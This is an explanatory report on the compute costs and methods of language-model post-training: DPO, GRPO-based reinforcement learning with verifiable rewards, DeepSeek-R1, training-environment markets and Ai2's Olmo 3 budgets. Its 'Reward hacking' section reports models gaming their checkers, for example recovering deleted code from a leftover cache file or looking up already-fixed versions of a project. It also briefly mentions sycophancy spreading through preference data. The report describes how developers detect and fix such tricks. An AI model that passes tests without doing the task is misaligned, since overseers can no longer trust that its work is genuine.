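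The method's gains stopped growing once the gap between the answers reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with the 32- or 14-billion one made the student worse than before. Both the preferred and the rejected answers became less likely during training. The researchers suspect that the student was learning to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

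Ai2 avoided this by making the gap very large. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. The two averaged 83.2 and 35.1 on the tests in the table's last row. Since the stronger one was well ahead of the Olmo model, the result doesn't show that Olmo learned from answers worse than its own. Ettinger and colleagues think SFT on the chosen answers failed because Olmo had already trained on better ones. DPO also lowered the score for following precise instructions from 79.7 to 75.2.

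Generating long reasoning takes more compute than generating short answers. If both models wrote 10,000 tokens for each of the 200,000 prompts, at the same slow speed as before, the pairs would have taken roughly 900 H100-hours, or $2,500. Ai2 has published no separate figure. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the final DPO run for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model took 286 GPU-hours, or about $780. Across the Olmo 3 models, however, DPO experiments used more than thirty times as much compute as the final runs.

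For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, Ai2 also tried to update its GPT-judged data. It used better models to write and judge the answers, but the new data worked no better than the old. Nearly all the answers were now good, so the pairs contained little contrast. Adding answers from weak models and always rejecting the worst answer raised the average score from 55.4 to 57.4. Delta pairs alone gave 57.6, and the two kinds together gave 60.4. About two-thirds of the gain from combining them came from one of the nine tests, so the case for doing so is weaker than the average suggests.

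Scores for conversation and logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while scores for competition mathematics were still improving. Ai2 therefore treated the number of pairs as a setting to tune, like the learning rate.

The larger model also wrote longer answers. In a fifth of the unfiltered delta pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, and the model trained on these pairs learned to be wordy. Ai2 limited the difference to 100 tokens in the conversational data. This lowered some mathematics scores at first, but the model did better after reinforcement learning, perhaps because shorter answers used the limited space better.

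### When the model learns the wrong difference

Length is only one of the differences a model can pick up by accident. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, examined what happens when every pair comes from the same two models. For any feature, such as the use of bullet points, the chance of identifying the chosen answer from that feature alone is

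accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × |p_chosen − p_rejected|

where each p is the share of that model's answers with the feature. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 20%, guessing by bullet points is right 80% of the time. The student can lower its loss by learning to write bullet points, and collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help.

The researchers found such shortcuts in real data. In pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, the chosen answer was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in a set built with many models and a judge. Answers from a pair of OLMo 2 models were almost the same length, but a simple classifier could still separate their answers to mathematics questions fairly well from formatting alone, and it separated another pair's answers perfectly.

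Training on the judged data raised the average score of OLMo 2 1B by 4.8 points, while training on data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 on average. The students trained on single pairs became much better at telling chosen from rejected answers, but their test scores hardly changed. When the researchers drew answers from nine models, still without a judge, three of four students improved more than with single pairs, but they remained well behind those trained on judged data.

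This contradicts Geng and colleagues, who found that answers from a single pair of models matched the judged data for OLMo 2 7B. The disagreement is more likely to come from the choice of the two models that write the answers, since some pairs differ mainly in quality and others mainly in style. The size of the student can't easily explain it, because Curci and colleagues saw the same problem in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. None of the students had more than 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently.

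Delta pairs are still a cheap way for a small team to start. Before training, the team can count how often the chosen answer is longer or has more headings, filter out the most lopsided pairs, and add answers from a few more models. It is also sensible to check the finished model for unrelated changes, because *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the habit of agreeing with users can spread through pairs that look neutral.

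### Why large labs dropped DPO

Small teams mostly use DPO because it takes little compute. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a reasoning model for Cantonese, took 327 GPU-hours of further pretraining, SFT and preference training combined, and 1,697 of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DPO also works for tasks such as advice or creative writing, where no program can check the answer.

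Preference training can help even when RLVR comes next. The SFT version of Olmo 3 7B averaged 70.1. DPO alone raised the average to 72.7, RLVR alone (1,000 steps) raised it to 71.9, and the two together raised it to 74.1. These are single runs, and differences of a point or so could be partly chance. But Ettinger and colleagues also found that the DPO version was more likely to solve a hard mathematics problem at least once in many attempts, which gives RLVR more correct answers to reward.

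Most frontier recipes published since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 nevertheless leave out DPO. Finbarr Timbers, who worked on post-training with Lambert at Ai2, says that developers usually still train on preferences, but do so in the reinforcement learning stage, for instance through a reward model.

Lambert hypothesizes that DPO mainly repairs flaws left by SFT on other models' answers. Olmo 3, for example, learned from answers by Qwen and DeepSeek models that were very different from what its own base model would have written. A large lab takes more of its SFT data from its own models and refines it over many rounds, so DPO would have less to repair. Lambert expects DPO to keep working for teams that are building a recipe from scratch, even if others look down on them for using it.

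Geng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The SFT version of Tülu 3 gained 6.2 points from training on their pairs. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through Meta's six rounds, gained only 0.4 when they trained it to prefer its own answers over those of a smaller Llama. But the two experiments used different pairs and tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Timbers replies that fashion may explain some of the change. He doubts that labs dropped preference training after rigorous experiments, and cites Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which went through several rounds of RLVR and then a traditional RLHF stage. He calls the gains from the RLHF stage "pretty massive" but gives no figures. The gains came from a reward model and reinforcement learning, so they are evidence for training on preferences, not for DPO specifically. They suggest that a model trained with a sophisticated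 recipe can still improve a lot by learning from comparisons.

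## Reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores a language model's answers with a program instead of a reward model, whose mistakes the language model can learn to exploit. In mathematics and programming, a short program can often do this by comparing the answer with the correct one or running the code against tests. RLVR needs questions and a way to check the answers, but no example answers to copy.

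### One training step

Each step has four parts:

1. The training program takes a prompt, such as a competition problem with a known answer.
2. The model writes several rollouts (complete attempts), with enough randomness that they differ.
3. The checker gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The program adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

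The most widely copied rule for the last part is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. It compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages add up to zero. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

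| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from these attempts, and the compute used to generate them is wasted. A rare success, however, has a very large effect.

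Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI. They report that developers often want a task to have a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%. At a 2% pass rate, at least one of 16 attempts succeeds only 28% of the time, and at least one of 64 succeeds 73% of the time. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Tasks that are too hard at first can become useful later, so a good collection has a wide range of difficulty.

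GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every token in it. For each token, training maximises

min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage) − β × drift

The ratio is the token's probability now divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With a clipping limit of 20%, for instance, making a token in a correct answer more likely stops increasing the objective once the ratio reaches 1.2. The drift term penalises moving away from a reference model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

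GRPO doesn't need the value model that PPO uses to predict the final score of a partly written answer. This score is particularly hard to predict for long reasoning, because the model may later correct an earlier mistake. When a program checks the answers, GRPO doesn't need a reward model either. That leaves two of PPO's four models, so GRPO needs half as much memory if all four are the same size. DeepSeek found that carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO on mathematics, so GRPO's main benefit is that it uses fewer computing resources.

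### Why generating the attempts takes so long

Generation uses most of the GPU time, even though generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on it. The chip has to generate an answer one token at a time, reading all the model's weights from memory for each one. During an update, it can process all the answer's tokens together because the text already exists.

An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it can read the 16 gigabytes of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model about 200 times a second. Generating one answer at that speed, with one token per reading, would use only 0.3% of the chip's peak computing speed. Generating many answers at once is much more efficient because each reading of the weights is used for all of them, but each answer also needs memory for its own earlier tokens.

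If generation runs at a tenth of the speed of a well-run training job, it takes 77% of the GPU time. Epoch AI similarly assumes in its cost estimates that chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% in pretraining. In Ai2's measurements for Olmo 3, generation also used most of the compute.

Differences in answer length waste more time. In the simplest arrangement, every GPU generates answers, waits for the longest answer on any GPU to finish, and then joins in the update. If most answers take 2,000 tokens and one takes 30,000, most of the GPUs are idle for most of the step.

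Asynchronous training has some GPUs generate answers while others update the model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested a version called PipelineRL. After each update, the training GPUs send the new weights to the generating GPUs, which use them to continue their half-written answers, so a single answer can come from several versions of the model. PipelineRL reached about the same final accuracy as an older asynchronous method but used less compute. It worked best when the training GPUs could get up to eight updates ahead of the generating GPUs.

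The trainers are then learning from slightly outdated answers, and correct for this using the ratio of new to old probabilities. Generators and trainers run different software, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token, and these small numerical errors can spoil the correction. Khatri and colleagues found that using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the estimated accuracy that training could eventually reach from 52% to 61%.

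Generators also don't have to be near the trainers. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, trained a model on clusters across three continents by sending weight updates through online storage. Pretraining is much harder to spread out this way because its chips have to exchange data constantly.

### DeepSeek-R1

RLVR became famous with DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how they first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without SFT. They applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base and rewarded correct answers and a simple format that separated the reasoning from the answer. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each. After 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

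During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's answers became much longer, and words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. This training included no examples of a model checking its own work. But the base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and Guo and colleagues think this allowed it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

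R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make a usable product, DeepSeek went back to the base model and alternated SFT with reinforcement learning. The table shows the scores after each stage. IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses another model to judge answers to general requests.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
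|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| SFT on thousands of readable reasoning examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| SFT on 800,000 examples, starting again from the base model | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The first SFT stage made the model much better at following instructions but lowered its mathematics score by 19 points, and the next two stages recovered those points. The final stage used reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training against them risked over-optimisation.

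Guo and colleagues put the cost at $294,000, assuming $2 an hour for 147,000 hours on H800s (a version of the H100 made for China). R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, creating the SFT data took 5,000, and R1 took 41,000. At the October 2026 H100 price, the same hours would cost about $403,000.

The largest cost that the $294,000 leaves out is the pretraining of the base model. Khatri and colleagues calculate that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, which implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours for pretraining, or $5.3 million at $2 an hour. The $294,000 also leaves out wages and development compute. DeepSeek first experimented with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100s. It also tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but their AIME results did not improve meaningfully. It tried two other training methods as well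 and later abandoned them.

DeepSeek also compared RLVR with distillation on the same small model, Qwen2.5-32B. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning brought it to 47.0% on AIME 2024, while SFT on R1's 800,000 examples brought it to 72.6%. The distilled version scored higher on all four tests, including programming (57.2% against 40.2%).

Distillation was probably also much cheaper. The 800,000 examples average 5,355 tokens, so training a 32-billion-parameter model on them for two or three passes would take 1,100 to 1,700 H100-hours and cost $3,100 to $4,700. If the attempts in the reinforcement learning run averaged 10,000 tokens and generation was as slow as assumed above, that run would take about 30,000 H100-hours and cost about $80,000. But distillation requires a stronger model that someone else has already paid to train.

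Small models may still benefit from RLVR. DeepSeek did not apply it to the distilled models but expected it to improve them substantially. Combining distillation with RLVR is also more useful to a small group than choosing one of them, because a distilled model solves more problems from the start and so has more successes to learn from.

### What small groups can do

Soon after R1 came out, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the doctoral student Jiayi Pan, reproduced the basic method on a very small scale. *TinyZero* trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on multiplication and on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to try different combinations and check its results. The developers say anyone can repeat the experiment for under $30, the price of 11 hours on an H100 today.

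The Tom's Hardware headline *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30* is accurate about the training method but could easily make the result sound broader than it was. R1 can answer questions in many subjects, while TinyZero learned two kinds of arithmetic puzzle. Countdown is also unusually well suited to RLVR, because even a weak model sometimes succeeds by luck and a program can check the answer instantly.

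DeepSeek had mixed results with small models on harder problems. Its early 7- and 16-billion-parameter models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. But reinforcement learning later brought Qwen2-Math-7B to 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek chose this model because it came out before the first reasoning models, so its training data could not have included their answers. The model's extensive mathematical pretraining probably explains why it succeeded where the earlier small models failed.

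Small groups have since used RLVR in larger projects. CantoneseLLM v2 spent 1,697 GPU-hours on it, which would cost about $4,600 at the October price. A very small LoRA adapter is often enough, so memory isn't a serious obstacle. The adapter has much less to store than in SFT because a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt.

Time is a bigger problem on a single card. If a gaming card generates 2,000 tokens a second from a small model, a step with 512 attempts of 2,000 tokens each takes almost nine minutes. A thousand such steps would take about six days, and programming tasks often need longer attempts.

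Small groups also have a harder time telling whether their methods work. Qwen2.5-Math improved on familiar tests even with random rewards, so a good score after a short run is weak evidence. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that look better with little compute end up worse with more.

### Reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying this problem. At the H100 price that would cost $1.1 million, and they used faster and more expensive GB200 chips. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 problems held out of training, and fitted the results to a curve:

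accuracy = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting accuracy, C is the compute spent so far, and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, doubling the compute from C_mid raises the share of that gain achieved from 50% to 80%, and doubling it again raises it to 94%.

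They combined the best existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL and trained the model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the results of the second half. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 hours predicted results up to 45,000 hours. ScaleRL's estimated ceiling was 61%, higher than that of any other published recipe they tested.

The loss formula and the more precise last layer changed the ceiling. The order of the training problems and the scaling of the advantages mostly affected how quickly the model approached it. A developer can therefore compare methods by extrapolating from shorter runs, but even these are expensive for a university group. The fits became reliable only when they excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and most first-round experiments ran for about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. The ceiling also applies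 only to one model and one set of training problems.

Large labs have greatly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1, its first reasoning model. In July 2025, xAI announced in *Grok 4* that it had used a cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". xAI did not publish the number of operations, so it is unclear how close the compute for reinforcement learning came to that for pretraining. The company also said it had expanded its checkable training data from mainly mathematics and code to many other subjects.

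Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, makes a stronger claim in *Introducing Composer 1.5*. It reports increasing reinforcement learning twentyfold over its previous model and using more compute for post-training than the base model's pretraining took. It doesn't name the base model or give either compute figure. A small company can exceed pretraining compute more easily than a large lab if it starts from a base model that took fairly little compute to pretrain.

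Cursor has gained a lot from post-training, but it also expects a better base model to help. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that, before applying reinforcement learning to its next model, Cursor continued pretraining Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 on more code, and found that a model that predicted text better also did better after reinforcement learning. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor says it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

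Cognition's results show that a model can keep improving after its original developer has trained it extensively with reinforcement learning. SWE-1.7, released in July 2026 and built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code, scored 42.3% on FrontierCode, a programming test that Cognition designed, compared with 30.1% for the original model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the score rose from 72.7% to 81.5%. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reported gains of 4.5 to 5.8 points over Kimi K3 on four tests. On the hardest of these, Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scored 27.3%, about half the score of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

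SWE-2's training also took account of what an attempt costs:

reward = success − λ × cost

Success is 0 or 1, and λ depends on how much effort the user requests. Training with a higher λ makes the model stop sooner, so one training run can produce both a quick mode that uses less compute and a slower, more capable one.

Researchers disagree about how much this compute is worth. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, credit it with major recent gains in capability. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that it mainly helps models make use of longer answers, which make every later use of the model more expensive. By his estimate, quoted by Epoch AI, it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of letting a model generate 100 times as much text. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, and that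 there is little public data on how reinforcement learning scales. The ScaleRL curves support Ord in one respect, because they flatten as the model approaches the ceiling. Developers can partly get around this by making new and harder tasks.

### The market for training environments

Training a model on mathematics takes little more than a list of questions and answers. Training it on office work or software development requires an environment in which it can take actions, such as a copy of a program's code or an imitation of a website. One environment may support hundreds of tasks, each with its own instructions and checker. For example, a copy of Excel could come with a task to make a table of revenue by region, and a program would compare the result with a finished spreadsheet.

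Specialised start-ups build many of these environments. Data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge have also entered the market, since they already have experts who can write tasks. Labs build some of their own, which keeps their priorities secret and avoids paying a supplier's margin. The buyers are mainly developers of leading models and well-funded younger companies.

Barber and Denain's interviews, from around the start of 2026, give these typical prices:

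| What the lab buys | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely up to $20,000 |
| A simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract for one quarter | Often hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the normal price |

A thousand tasks would cost $200,000 to $2 million. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that labs spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during training, which adds $2.4 million for the thousand. A badly made task can therefore waste more money on compute than it cost to buy. One researcher complained that many suppliers use AI to produce copies of websites so full of bugs that they are useless for training.

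Estimates of total spending vary widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic actually spends tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. Both figures can be right, because the first is a possible future budget and the second covers contracts signed in 2025. Both are far below the about $19 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute for research and development in 2026.

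Companies can also generate tasks automatically. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, because its models were solving most of their training problems and had little left to learn from them. In one method, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to write it again. The program's existing tests check the result, so nobody has to write a new checker. Small groups can get some environments for free from a public collection run by Prime Intellect, which also pays people to contribute.

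### Reward hacking

A model can get the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file in one of the feature-removal tasks, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code. In another case, it worked backwards from compiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Models have also looked up later versions of a project, where a programmer had already fixed the bug.

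GRPO can quickly make a rare trick common. If one of sixteen attempts passes the test by cheating and the others fail, that attempt gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a legitimate solution would. Lucky guesses cause a milder version of this problem. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random will be right in about four of sixteen attempts, and training will reinforce whatever reasoning came before those answers.

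When DeepSeek trained R1 against its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept increasing but the model got worse at competitive programming, which is the usual sign of over-optimisation. A separate test such as competitive programming may not reveal a trick that works only in certain environments, so developers also have to examine the model's attempts. There are far too many for people to read, and Cursor used AI agents to find the cases above.

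Once developers find a trick, they can delete the leftover file, block the website or write a stricter test. Some check a new environment many times before using it. For SWE-2, Cognition used earlier versions of the model to find weaknesses in its checkers, then fixed those weaknesses and repeated the process. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered resistance to reward hacking the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

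A program can pass all its tests and still be badly designed, and many kinds of work have no such tests. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it could not reliably check them. A legal memo or a business plan is even harder to check, since its quality depends partly on judgement.

Some developers are now extending reinforcement learning to this kind of work by designing a separate way of scoring each task. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes training the open model GLM-5.3 Flash this way for finance, law, consulting and operations. The model's average score on six tests of professional work rose by 4.1 points. On the company's own tests, the new model also scored higher than Claude Fable 5 and cost $0.13 a task, compared with $8.19 for Claude Fable 5. Paper Instruments designed both those tests and the training, so independent tests would be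 better evidence.

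## What a full training recipe costs an independent lab

An independent lab that wants a general-purpose assistant has to run SFT, DPO and RLVR one after another. Few labs publish what the whole sequence costs. Ai2 has published GPU-hours for its post-trained model Tülu 3 (November 2024) and, in much more detail, for Olmo 3, released a year later. The dollar figures below use Ai2's price of $2 per H100-hour unless otherwise noted. At the October 2026 price of $2.74, they would be 37% higher.

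### Tülu 3

Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. After SFT and DPO, Ai2 used about 30,000 prompts for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name it introduced. The prompts were either math problems or precise instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Lambert and Timbers treat SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order, as the standard open recipe of 2024.

*Tülu 3* gives the number of GPUs and the running time of each final run, which multiply to these GPU-hours:

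| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 192 | 3,200 |
| DPO | 80 | 1,216 |
| Reward model | 72 | Reused from the smaller model |
| RLVR | 520 | 2,880 |
| Total | 864 | 7,296 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $1,700 | $14,600 |

The recipe includes a reward model because Ai2 used PPO for RLVR, and PPO's value model worked best when it started as a copy of a reward model. The program that checked the answers still supplied all the rewards.

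RLVR took 60% of the smaller model's training hours but raised its average score on Ai2's tests by only 0.4 points, while DPO took 9% of the hours and raised it by 4.1 points. Most of the gain from RLVR was in the subjects it covered, such as school mathematics, where the score rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. RLVR didn't change the 70-billion-parameter model's average.

Ai2 also compared two ways to train on preferences, DPO and PPO. One DPO run took about 4 hours on eight GPUs, and one PPO run took about 28 hours on sixteen, which is fourteen times as much compute. PPO scored slightly lower. Ai2 thought more tuning might have improved it, but the team could test many more ideas with DPO using the same compute.

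Ai2 ran out of budget while training the largest Tülu 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) took 46 hours on 256 GPUs, or 11,776 GPU-hours ($24,000), for only 75 training steps. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 59.9% to 67.3% and was still improving when Ai2 had to stop.

Interconnects' *The state of post training 2025* guesses that Meta spent more than $50 million post-training the same Llama 3.1 base models. That figure includes a team of about 200 people and a lot of human data, while the table covers only the computing time of the final runs. Ai2 also avoided some of Meta's costs by using answers and judgements from GPT-4o.

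### Olmo 3's final runs

For Olmo 3, Ai2 pretrained its own base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which first writes out a long chain of reasoning. Morrison and colleagues measured the GPU-hours and electricity of every stage:

| Model | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Total GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
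| 7B Instruct | 167 | 225 | 3,777 | 4,169 | $8,300 |
| 7B Think | Shared | 286 | 9,760 | 10,046 | $20,000 |
| 32B Instruct | 647 | 775 | 5,706 | 7,128 | $14,000 |
| 32B Think | Shared | 661 | 95,900 | 96,561 | $193,000 |

These totals leave out a training stage shared by Instruct and Think. Ai2 first fine-tuned each base model on about 22 billion tokens of reasoning examples, then trained both versions from the result. It started Instruct from there because doing so improved the model's mathematics and code without making its answers longer. This shared SFT took 2,409 GPU-hours for the 7B model and 18,070 for the 32B model. A lab that wanted only the 32B Instruct model would still have to pay for it, which raises the cost from $14,000 to about $50,000. For 32B Think, the total becomes $229,000.

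Post-training 32B Think used 17 times as much electricity as post-training 32B Instruct, mainly because it involved more text. Think's rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, with a limit of 32,768, and Ai2 also trained it for more steps. In total, Ai2 trained Think on about 18.7 billion tokens of rollouts, compared with 564 million for Instruct.

Generating those attempts accounted for 87% of the electricity in Think's own post-training. GPUs that generate text draw about 600 watts, close to their maximum. The GPUs that update the model drew only 130 to 220 watts because they spent roughly three-quarters of the time waiting for new attempts. By the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, training on 18.7 billion tokens should take about 2,500 H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, but Ai2 had to keep its training GPUs available for 27,400 H100-hours.

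The 13.5-fold gap in GPU-hours is smaller than the gap in electricity because a waiting GPU uses little power but still adds to the GPU-hours. A lab that rents its hardware pays the same price whether a GPU is working or waiting, so the gap in GPU-hours matters more for its budget.

Ai2 reduced the waste by replacing finished requests with new ones immediately, which saved an estimated 54% of the generating capacity. Together with other changes, this made reinforcement learning four times as fast, according to Ettinger and colleagues. Moving SFT to the software Ai2 uses for pretraining made that stage eight times as fast. At the old speed, the shared SFT for the 32B model would have cost almost $300,000 instead of $36,000.

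### The extra three weeks for Olmo 3.1

After releasing Olmo 3, Ai2 continued the best 32B Think run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The extension took the run from 750 steps to 2,300 and improved several mathematics and instruction-following scores by four points or more. The scores had not levelled off when Ai2 stopped for lack of compute.

Twenty-one days on 224 GPUs is 112,896 GPU-hours, or $226,000, which is more than the table's total for 32B Think. That line therefore can't cover both releases, and Morrison and colleagues don't specify which one it describes. The improvements they quote for RLVR match the first release. But reinforcement learning for that release lasted about five days, and Ai2 lost at least one of them to technical faults. Using 95,900 GPU-hours in five days would take about 800 GPUs running without a break.

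The hours fit the extension better. The ratio of training hours to generating hours is exactly 2 to 5, the same as the ratio of 64 GPUs training to 160 generating. A run on those 224 GPUs would have used 95,900 GPU-hours in just under 18 days, so the line may cover the extension but not the time it was stopped.

If the line describes the first release, post-training Olmo 3.1 Think took about 209,000 GPU-hours and cost $419,000, not counting the shared SFT. If it describes the extension, the cost of the first five days of reinforcement learning must be added to the $226,000, and that cost depends on how many GPUs Ai2 used. Either way, $193,000 is too low for the model that people now download.

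Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considers the extension's duration a greater burden than its compute. The extension used about a tenth as many GPU-hours as the 32B base model, but it lasted more than twice as long as all the post-training for the first release. A small lab that can run only one such job at a time has to delay its next model by three weeks.

### What the headline price leaves out

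Ettinger and colleagues estimate that Olmo 3 Think 32B cost $2.75 million. The estimate is based on using 1,024 GPUs, at $2 per GPU-hour, for the 56 days from the start of pretraining to the evaluation of the finished model. About 47 of those days went to the base model and 9 to post-training. The figure includes crashes, waiting time and a search for good learning rates, so it is more complete than one that counts only successful runs. It excludes what Ai2 spent developing the recipe before pretraining began.

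Finding that recipe took far more compute. Across both model sizes and all versions, Ai2 used 8.34 million GPU-hours, and 82.2% of them went to development:

| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Share for development | Cost of all hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% | $8.1 million |
| Midtraining and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% | $5.0 million |
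| SFT | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% | $600,000 |
| DPO | 67,000 | 1,900 | 97.1% | $135,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 91.8% | $2.8 million |
| Total | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 82.2% | $16.7 million |

The $16.7 million is six times the headline figure, but it also covers the 7B models and the Instruct versions. For post-training alone, the final runs cost $277,000 and all the work cost $3.6 million, thirteen times as much. The $3.6 million is the best available estimate of what it costs an independent lab to develop a full post-training recipe of this kind, excluding data and wages.

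Thirteen times is near the low end of Lambert's rule of thumb, which is that developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs. For Tülu 3, Ai2 ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on models of about 7 billion parameters. If a thousand of them had each taken 80 GPU-hours, as the final 8B DPO run did, they would have used 80,000 GPU-hours, about ten times as many as the final runs of the 8B and 70B models combined.

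Ai2 used another 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to generate synthetic examples and find prompts of suitable difficulty for reinforcement learning. These hours can't simply be added to the 8.34 million, because Morrison and colleagues count the two processors in each of Frontier's AMD MI250X chips separately, and each processor draws about a third as much power as an H100 and does less work. They estimate, though, that generating the data used slightly more electricity than all of Olmo 3's final training runs, including pretraining.

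Wages could easily exceed the cost of post-training compute. The Olmo 3 paper lists 67 authors. If thirty people had worked on the models for a year and each cost Ai2 $200,000, that would have added $6 million.

### Where the development hours go

Some of the hours go to versions of the final run that the lab doesn't use. For the shared SFT of the 32B model, Ai2 trained four versions at once, each with a different learning rate and each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, then merged two of them. Only those two appear among the final runs. The others cost $37,000, although nobody could have known in advance which two to train.

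Scores also vary by chance, which is another reason to repeat a run. Ai2 trained the 70B Tülu 3 three times with the same SFT data and settings but a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples. The average scores were 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and Ai2 kept the best. A lab that had the budget for only one run might have scored 2.6 points lower, a bigger difference than RLVR made to the average score at either size.

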